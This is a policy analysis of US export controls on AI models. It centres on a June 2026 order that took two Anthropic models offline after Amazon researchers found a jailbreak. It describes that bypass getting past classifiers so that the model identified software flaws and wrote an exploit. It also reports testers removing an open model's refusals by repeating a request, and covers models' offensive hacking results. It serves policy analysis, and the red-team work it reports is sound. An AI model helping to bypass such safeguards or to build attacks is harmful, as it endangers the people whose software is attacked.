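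The main argument for the exemption is that advance warning lets people get around a control. BIS (2023) explained that a six-month delay in its October 2022 chip rule would have helped companies adjust but also given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS therefore tends to issue urgent controls as interim final rules.

This has a drawback. BIS received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule and responded to them a year later, in its next set of chip rules. One commenter complained that BIS had seemed unprepared to answer questions about the rule. BIS agreed that a longer delay before rules take effect reduces confusion, and it gave companies 30 days to prepare for most of the 2023 changes.

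An interim final rule applies to every exporter and, through the foreign direct product rule, to many foreign factories. This breadth makes it slow to write, because officials have to define the items precisely enough for thousands of companies to tell whether they are covered, and other agencies have to review the text. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

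### How quickly recent chip rules took effect

The table counts the days from a measure's release or publication to the date when companies had to comply.

| Measure | Released or published | Companies had to comply | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Nvidia about its A100 and H100 chips | 26 August 2022 | 26 August 2022 | 0 |
| First chip rules | 7 October 2022 | 7 to 21 October 2022 | 0 to 14 |
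| Wider chip rules | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 for most provisions | 31 |
| Letter to Nvidia applying the wider rules early | 23 October 2023 | 23 October 2023 | 0 |
| Rules on chipmaking equipment and memory | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024, or 31 December for some items | 0 to 29 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 January 2025 | 15 May 2025 for most provisions | 120, but BIS dropped the rule first |
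| Due Diligence Rule | 16 January 2025 | 16 January 2025, or 31 January for some provisions | 0 to 15 |

In 2022 BIS used letters to restrict chips while it was still preparing a rule. Nvidia told investors that its letter applied immediately to sales to China and Russia, and AMD received a similar one. The general rule came 42 days after Nvidia's letter, and its restrictions on AI chips took effect two weeks after that. For those eight weeks, the letters covered the two most important American companies in this market. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) describes the use of such letters as a growing practice.

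The 2022 letter to Nvidia also soon needed exceptions. Within a week, the government had allowed the company to continue the exports it needed to develop the H100 and to keep filling orders through Hong Kong for a year. BIS might have avoided this by consulting Nvidia first, but then Nvidia's customers might have heard about the restriction too.

In October 2023 BIS used a letter to shorten the transition period for Nvidia. Companies were supposed to have until 17 November, but Nvidia learned on 23 October that the license requirement already applied to its main data-center chips. That took away 25 days in which Chinese customers could have stocked up on those chips, though other chip sellers kept the full period.

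The December 2024 rules took legal effect on the day of their release, but companies had until the end of the month to comply with some of the new controls, including those on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before it left office. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Close allies could get advanced AI chips without a license, a middle group could expect approval, and countries such as China could expect refusal. The rule also restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models, which no general American control had done before.

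The rule took legal effect at once, but Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) notes that companies didn't have to comply with most of it until 15 May, and with a few provisions until January 2026. On 13 May, two days before the main compliance date, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told companies that it wouldn't enforce it. As a result, companies never had to comply with most of the restrictions.

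The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS included it in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). So when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the regulations still contained a control on model weights that BIS had promised not to enforce, and the department imposed its restrictions by private letter.

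BIS published the Due Diligence Rule one day after the AI Diffusion Rule, to make chip factories and packaging companies check their customers more carefully. Its last delayed provisions applied from 31 January 2025, and it is still in force. The long delay probably wasn't the only reason the AI Diffusion Rule failed, since it was much more controversial than the Due Diligence Rule and the new administration could also have repealed it after its 15 May deadline. But by then officials would have had to lift a working restriction after companies had rearranged contracts and applied for licenses, whereas before 15 May they only had to tell companies to ignore the deadline.

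### Emergency powers and new laws

The president can also act without BIS. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad and then restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The order can take effect the same day, and the emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. This power covers payments and services as well as goods, so it might apply to online access to a model more easily than export law does.

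An order under the Act is also easier to challenge in court. The Act doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials", and judges can review how agencies carry out an emergency order. In August 2020 President Trump used the Act against the video app TikTok. Seven weeks later, a federal judge blocked the ban on new downloads hours before it was due to begin, partly because of that exception. An AI developer could argue that its model's answers, or even its weights, are informational materials too.

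A new statute can settle such doubts, but Congress rarely moves quickly. The TikTok law shows how fast it can act. On 5 March 2024, House members introduced a bill to force the app's sale, and President Biden signed it 50 days later as part of a larger package. The law allowed 270 days for a sale. When the deadline came in January 2025, the incoming president chose not to enforce the law.

More often, agencies wait for years or act without a new law. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to control rented computing power. But in November 2026 it issued a rule under its existing authority. WilmerHale describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, and a company challenging the rule can cite BIS's earlier support for the bill.

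### What a company can do about it

A company has few ways to fight an export control. Courts can overturn most agencies' decisions as arbitrary or poorly reasoned, but the U.S. Code exempts export controls from this kind of review and from public comment. A company can argue only that the control violates the Constitution or that BIS clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

Such arguments are hard to win and take time. BIS put the Chinese textile company Changji Esquel on the Entity List in July 2020 over forced labor. The company sued, arguing that the 2018 Act didn't let BIS list companies for human rights violations. Two years after the listing, an appeals court refused to suspend it. Cremean also concludes that courts tend to uphold agencies' decisions about exports.

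Appeals inside the government aren't very independent. A company has 45 days to appeal many decisions to the under secretary who runs BIS. A company on the Entity List can ask the committee to remove it, but a single department can block the request. In an emergency that lasts weeks, a company's best option is usually to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

### Whether BIS has enough people

BIS has taken on much more work with almost no increase in the staff who write rules and review licenses. That staff had 218 positions in 2024, one more than in 2013, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). In those years the United States imposed broad controls on Russia and wrote its first rules on AI chips. The enforcement branch grew by 76 positions to 247, but it is also stretched. BIS (2025) told Congress in its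 budget request that each agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads.

Timura and Toussaint (2026) report in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that BIS, a 500-person agency, had also lost a series of longtime officials and was issuing new regulations more slowly. According to Warren's letter, BIS processed 30,500 license applications in 2025, about 20 percent below its 2019–2023 average. Miller & Chevalier attribute part of the slowdown to a long government shutdown.

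Congress raised BIS's budget by $44 million for 2026, and the agency has asked for another large increase for 2027. Most of the new money is for catching violators, and S&P Global reports that BIS wants to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. More agents would make existing controls work better but wouldn't help much with drafting a new rule in the weeks after a dangerous capability appears. When Republican congressman Keith Self asked whether Congress should review BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

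BIS chose to delay in two cases, so staffing doesn't explain everything. It left about 100 companies off the Entity List even though the committee had already approved adding them and most of the work was done. It also finished the rule on affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it, and has since extended the suspension, according to PRIA's *Commerce Bureau Reviews Export Tech Explanation Form*.

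### What fast letters cost

Critics argue that BIS gets speed by accepting narrow reach, secrecy and a weak legal basis. They are right about some of this.

A letter binds only the company that receives it. This mattered little in 2022, because few companies sold advanced AI chips, and it may matter little while only one developer has a capability. It matters much more once competitors catch up. A lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily in 2023 complained that letters restrict items that aren't on the public control list, so companies selling similar products don't face the same rules. BIS can send more letters, but only after officials notice another company with the same capability, and a letter to an American developer can't restrict a model built in China.

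The secrecy mostly covers the government's reasons. Anthropic announced its letter the same day, and Nvidia disclosed its 2022 letter within a week because investors needed to know. But in June 2026 the public didn't get the text of the order, its legal basis or an official account of the danger. Just Security points out that other developers therefore couldn't tell whether their own models had the same problem. Some suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labeled a supply chain risk in February.

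BIS could publish its reasons for issuing letters in a form that doesn't endanger national security, as it must when it issues a temporary denial order. It would have good reason to keep some details private, since a full explanation might teach attackers how to get around a model's safeguards.

Doubts about a letter's legal basis matter less in practice than they seem to. The Anthropic letter may have relied on too broad a reading of the law, but the company had no quick way to prove it. Formal rules haven't been more durable than letters. The AI Diffusion Rule went through the full process but never took practical effect, while the 2022 letters remained effective until a rule replaced them.

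The best case for private letters is that nothing else reliably takes effect within a day. Letters give buyers no time to stockpile, and officials can withdraw one without rewriting the regulations if they turn out to be wrong. Kessler also told Congress that companies now know BIS can limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate with the voluntary review process. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that private letters are increasingly replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

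A bill from Republican congressman Michael McCaul would keep the letters but make each one expire after 60 days unless BIS published it or turned it into a regulation, according to Congress.wiki's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). BIS would have met this deadline for its 2022 letter to Nvidia, because the general restrictions on AI chips took effect 56 days later. The April 2025 letter about Nvidia's H20 chip would have expired in June unless BIS had published it, since no general rule had followed by then. BIS would probably find the deadline harder to meet now than in 2022, because it has fewer experienced officials and would have to define a new kind of product.

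## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

A letter from the Commerce Department to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 led to two AI models going offline worldwide in under five hours, and bringing them back took almost three weeks. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

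### The two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange and blocked anything that looked like dangerous hacking help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software. About 200 firms had some access to Mythos through the program by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

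Under this arrangement, someone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would be using something close to Mythos 5, which is why a bypass could cause such alarm.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had notified officials of the release several times and they hadn't objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claims it had explicit approval.

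### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. They found a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards and led it to identify software flaws, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem during a call with White House officials about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day. He also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models were a concern, not just Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by Friday morning.

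Accounts of Friday conflict, and they come mostly from unnamed people with a reason to blame the other side. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm, Washington time, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it wouldn't describe. According to Nolan, a source familiar with Anthropic said the company hadn't heard of any such threat before.

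Anthropic kept the models online. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction to announce the export controls, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

| Date and time | Event | Time from the letter |
|---|---|---|
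| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | 3 days before |
| 11 June | Amazon warns officials | 1 day before |
| 12 June, 1 pm | By Anthropic's account, officials set a 90-minute deadline | 4 hours 21 minutes before |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter | 0 |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for everyone | About 4 hours 40 minutes after |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | 14 days after |
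| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models | 18 days after |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 19 days after |

In the Larkfield example, officials spent five weeks testing the model and arguing before they restricted it. The government restricted the two Anthropic models within about a day of Amazon's warning, and most of the testing and arguing came afterwards.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

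Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy of his letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied until further notice, and violating it could bring criminal and civil penalties.

To obey the order while still serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality as well as their location. Without permanent residency, a French student in Boston is a foreign person, and so is a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's headquarters. A company can often guess a user's country from their internet connection, but not their citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and no transition period in which to build one, so it blocked access for everyone.

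The Commerce Department may have wanted the models shut down for everyone. The US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realizing that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the department used the rule about foreigners to force a general shutdown under a law that covers exports. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

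### How Anthropic got the models back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department staff the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Nobody had published any conditions for lifting the order. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what the criteria were and who would decide.

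According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic initially wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate, so it made more. The White House science office, the national cyber director and the Treasury also joined the technical talks, and agency heads approved the changes one by one. Several departments seem to have had to agree informally before the order could be lifted, although issuing it had not required formal agreement from other departments.

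On 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions. Fable 5 stayed restricted, although it had more safeguards. Officials could name everyone who would get Mythos 5, which they couldn't do for a public product like Fable 5.

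Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

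Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back mainly for approved American organizations. Some foreign defenders therefore lacked access even after the order no longer applied. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, and Axios reported on 3 July that it was still unclear when and how allied countries would get the models.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's claim that CAISI found the first changes inadequate, although CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong in general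 and still wanted this weakness fixed.

Anthropic also made promises that could speed up the response to the next discovery. It said it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign engineers to work with the testers, and provide computing power for their tests. It also said it would notify officials when it finds a serious jailbreak and let them test the fix.

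### The dispute over the bypass

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts Sacks's claim that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue.

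Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions ordinary defenders ask.

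Anthropic's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure lets through only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and says Amazon's bypass got only this kind of harmless material through and did not reach the dangerous abilities.

The comparison with other models is strong evidence about what Amazon got out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what someone with a better technique could get. Amazon had found its technique within two days of the launch, and officials could reasonably worry about what a hostile intelligence service might find in two months. Anthropic could point out that none of the testing had found a universal jailbreak, but it accepted that someone would probably find one eventually.

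The government's demands went further than this worry could justify. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build. Officials eventually accepted a fix for one technique and a set of promises.

Another official gave a different reason on the night of the order, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. This reason concerned the model's capabilities, so a better classifier would not address it. The public record doesn't show whether the government had strengthened those defenses by 30 June.

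Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to obtain. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. A scale like this would help in an emergency only if officials had agreed to it beforehand, since they are unlikely to accept a score from the company whose model they are investigating.

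### Earlier concern about Mythos

The administration was already considering export controls before Fable 5 was released publicly. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations that would get Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarize. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for considering it linked to China.

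The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this, a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to the company said Anthropic cut the firm off without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch on 9 June.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Semafor later connected the administration's concern about China-linked partners to the Korean firm, so these may be two accounts of the same events. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

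In July, a House member asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about reports that Jassy had raised the alarm. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny them but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

An agency that already wanted controls may have had an evaluation ready, and Amazon's call may have determined the timing. A US official also told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the issue came up. But the government had less than a day to run those tests and hasn't published them.

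### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. One is the 2018 Act's provision for interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits the order well. The four members of Congress asked whether agencies had first identified the models as an emerging technology through the public process the Act requires. The regulation applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for basing a worldwide rule on that concern.

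A more basic question is whether using a model remotely counts as an export at all. When a programmer in Lyon asks Fable 5 to check some code, Anthropic's servers receive the request and send back an answer, but the model's weights stay where they are. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network in this way isn't an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

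Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on foreigners inside the United States. Serving Fable to them counts as an export only if the company "releases" technology or source code to them. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works. Fable users never see the model's weights, design or source code.

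The government's best answer is probably based on distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories copy abilities from its models this way, so access can transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet giving a foreigner in the United States that program doesn't count as a deemed export. Distillation also takes many questions, so it would be a better reason to limit heavy users than to ban a single question.

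Rozenshtein, writing for Lawfare before the text of the letter was public, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework plausible on its face. Export law most clearly covers the models' weights, but controlling those would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not its ordinary customers. The law might also cover some of the models' answers, because controlled technology includes information needed to use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein doubts that it covers merely using a model, and notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to fill that gap.

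If only dangerous answers are exports, the government can justify blocking every answer only by showing that the safeguards don't reliably stop the dangerous ones, which was also at issue in the argument over the bypass. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never identified any dangerous answers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

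Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use the temporary 0Y521 category for models with certain abilities. That would give every developer the same threshold, though BIS would still have to decide whether a control on a model also covers its remote use.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the order. It had built its platform around Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government for cutting off* reports that Legion said each day without the model eroded its ability to survive.

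Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act and that the model counts as informational material. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order is partly advocacy for its client.

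The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether remote use is an export. Another suit could easily end the same way, because an order that lasts 18 days can end before a judge reaches that question. The Commerce Department could still send a similar letter to another company, which would face the same legal uncertainty.

### What the order contained

The order gave the government complete control over access to the two models for two weeks. Nobody, including foreign intelligence services, could use Fable 5 or look for a better way around its safeguards. If a serious undiscovered jailbreak existed, the shutdown delayed its discovery by 19 days and gave Anthropic time to improve its classifiers.

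The order did almost nothing to contain the ability Amazon had shown, because attackers could get the same results from models that stayed available throughout, including Kimi K2.7. Public evidence is not enough to measure how much the order did to contain any undiscovered ability, but the effect was probably larger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, whose few users Anthropic had already chosen.

The government might have got most of this benefit from a narrower measure. Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online, or limited it to existing business customers, while it trained the new classifier. Officials say they tried for hours to get a voluntary pause, and they told Politico that export controls were a last resort. But if Anthropic's account is right, they gave the company 90 minutes and no technical details, which was not enough for it to propose a narrower fix.

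### What it cost defenders and customers

Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Those users kept access to its older models, so most lost an improvement rather than a whole service. Companies like Legion that had built products on Fable 5 were worse off.

In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy reports that the security executives who called the threat overstated also wrote in their open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. They said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so attackers had other options. The loss to defenders was probably more concentrated than the executives suggested. Fable 5 already refused many security tasks, so the Glasswing partners that had just received Mythos 5 lost the most. The approved American partners waited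 at least 14 days to regain access.

Anthropic's foreign employees couldn't use Mythos 5 for the same 14 days or Fable 5 for 18 days. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

The order also unsettled investors, since AI companies are counting on customers around the world. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that it wasn't great news for American technology firms if it proved more than a blip, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). The order came weeks after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public.

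The order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress told reporters, according to Nolan. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to officials on a call about something else. A day later Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion, had to withdraw its two newest models. Another investor or business partner in that position might tell only the developer, and officials would then hear about the danger later or not at all.

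## Model weights and the moment of release

The Commerce Department could cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one evening because Anthropic had kept the weights private. If the company had posted the weights for download on 9 June, the same letter would have shut down Anthropic's service but left every downloaded copy running.

### Copying, running and training

Copying weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on one consumer hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about three and a half hours.

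Once weights are public, the developer also loses its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, says that a developer can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, or ban their users. It can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. The institute's testers rarely needed to do this. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, they repeated the request a few times until it complied.

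According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government therefore has to watch only a handful of companies with enormous data centers before a model's weights are released, but afterward it would have to watch everyone who owns or rents a good server.

### Which steps governments can't reverse

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies extreme risks from AI. The paper lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, should they ever want to. It rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

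Two of those five concern knowledge. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, and nobody can make them forget a method. Estimates of this progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 33,000 next year at the low end of that range and fewer than 2,000 at the high end. A switch to a much more efficient kind of AI would be just as permanent.

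The other three are developing a "catastrophically dangerous" model, releasing one, and releasing one that can survive and copy itself without human help. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself, substantially help build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

Barnett argues that development is irreversible because a company can delete a model it hasn't released but can't prove it has done so. Training spreads many copies across many chips and saves more along the way, and the developer's own staff could hide one, so a rival government would have no way to check that every copy was gone.

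This is a serious problem for a treaty under which the United States and China both promise not to have a certain model, but it matters much less for an export control. The June order worked without anyone deleting anything, and the Commerce Department could lift it 18 days later. A government that only wants to keep a capability from spreading can't reverse a release.

Barnett's claim about hardware is mostly right for today's largest open models, though "a few" chips is a low estimate. AMD used eight to test Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the developers of vLLM, a common program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines if there are many users. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a setup with 64 or more chips and says that K3 is open but that most people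 who have it can't run it.

Someone with less hardware has to use a weaker model. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

But the largest open model isn't necessarily the most dangerous one. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the best open model at hacking, and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts it at a minimum of 217 gigabytes, about a seventh the size of K3. Cornelißen calls the hardware requirement brutal, which is true for a hobbyist, but a criminal group could afford it and an intelligence service could do so easily.

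Using such a model is also cheap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Restricting chips after a release can't stop a determined attacker from using the model, but it can reduce the damage by limiting how many such attacks someone can run at once.

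### The American control on weights

The United States has had one general control on model weights. It was ECCN 4E091, a Commerce Control List entry that BIS created in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The interim final rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. Training a model of that size would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month at typical efficiency. Exporting these weights to any country required a license. BIS would normally approve applications for close allies and refuse the rest, according to National Law Review. A companion rule extended the control to some weights that foreign companies had produced with American technology.

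The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the control partly by arguing that sending a model abroad raises the risk that someone will steal or divert it, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country. The bureau aimed to allow the best American weights abroad only under strict security.

Like other American export rules, the control excluded published weights. Its threshold also rose automatically. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, a closed model was exempt if it had been trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If someone had released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt, wherever the open model came from.

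This made some sense, since guarding a model achieves little if anyone can download an equivalent one. But the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. A small model specialized for hacking could fall below the threshold, while a large one with no particular hacking ability would need a license. A single release by a foreign company could also have lifted the control on American models more dangerous than the one released.

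BIS never enforced any of this, and in November 2026 it removed both 4E091 and the companion rule, National Law Review (2026) reports.

BIS can still restrict unpublished weights by sending the developer an is-informed letter, as it did in June, or by using the temporary 0Y521 category. It can also require a license for weights going to a company on the Entity List. But it no longer has a standing rule that applies to every developer before anything goes wrong.

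The hardest case would be an American company that plans to publish a dangerous model. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open model. If testers had found something alarming in November, BIS could have sent Amazon a letter requiring a license for the release. Amazon could have replied that it needed no license because the regulations exempt whatever a company publishes. A judge might have had to settle the dispute, and the letter would have been useful only if it arrived before the upload.

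### Kimi K3, 16 to 27 July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. This gave governments an unusually clear deadline, 11 days after the launch.

British and American testers used seven of them. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. One test, ExploitBench, measured how far the model got in building an attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the best open model at hacking. The other test was the simulated attack on a company network that K3 completed once.

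| Result | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws it exploited to run its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the table suggests.

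On these numbers, K3 was a difficult case for an emergency restriction. It was clearly better than any earlier open model, but four closed models already on the market had completed the same network attack. Unlike K3's developer, the developers of those closed models could still block a dangerous user.

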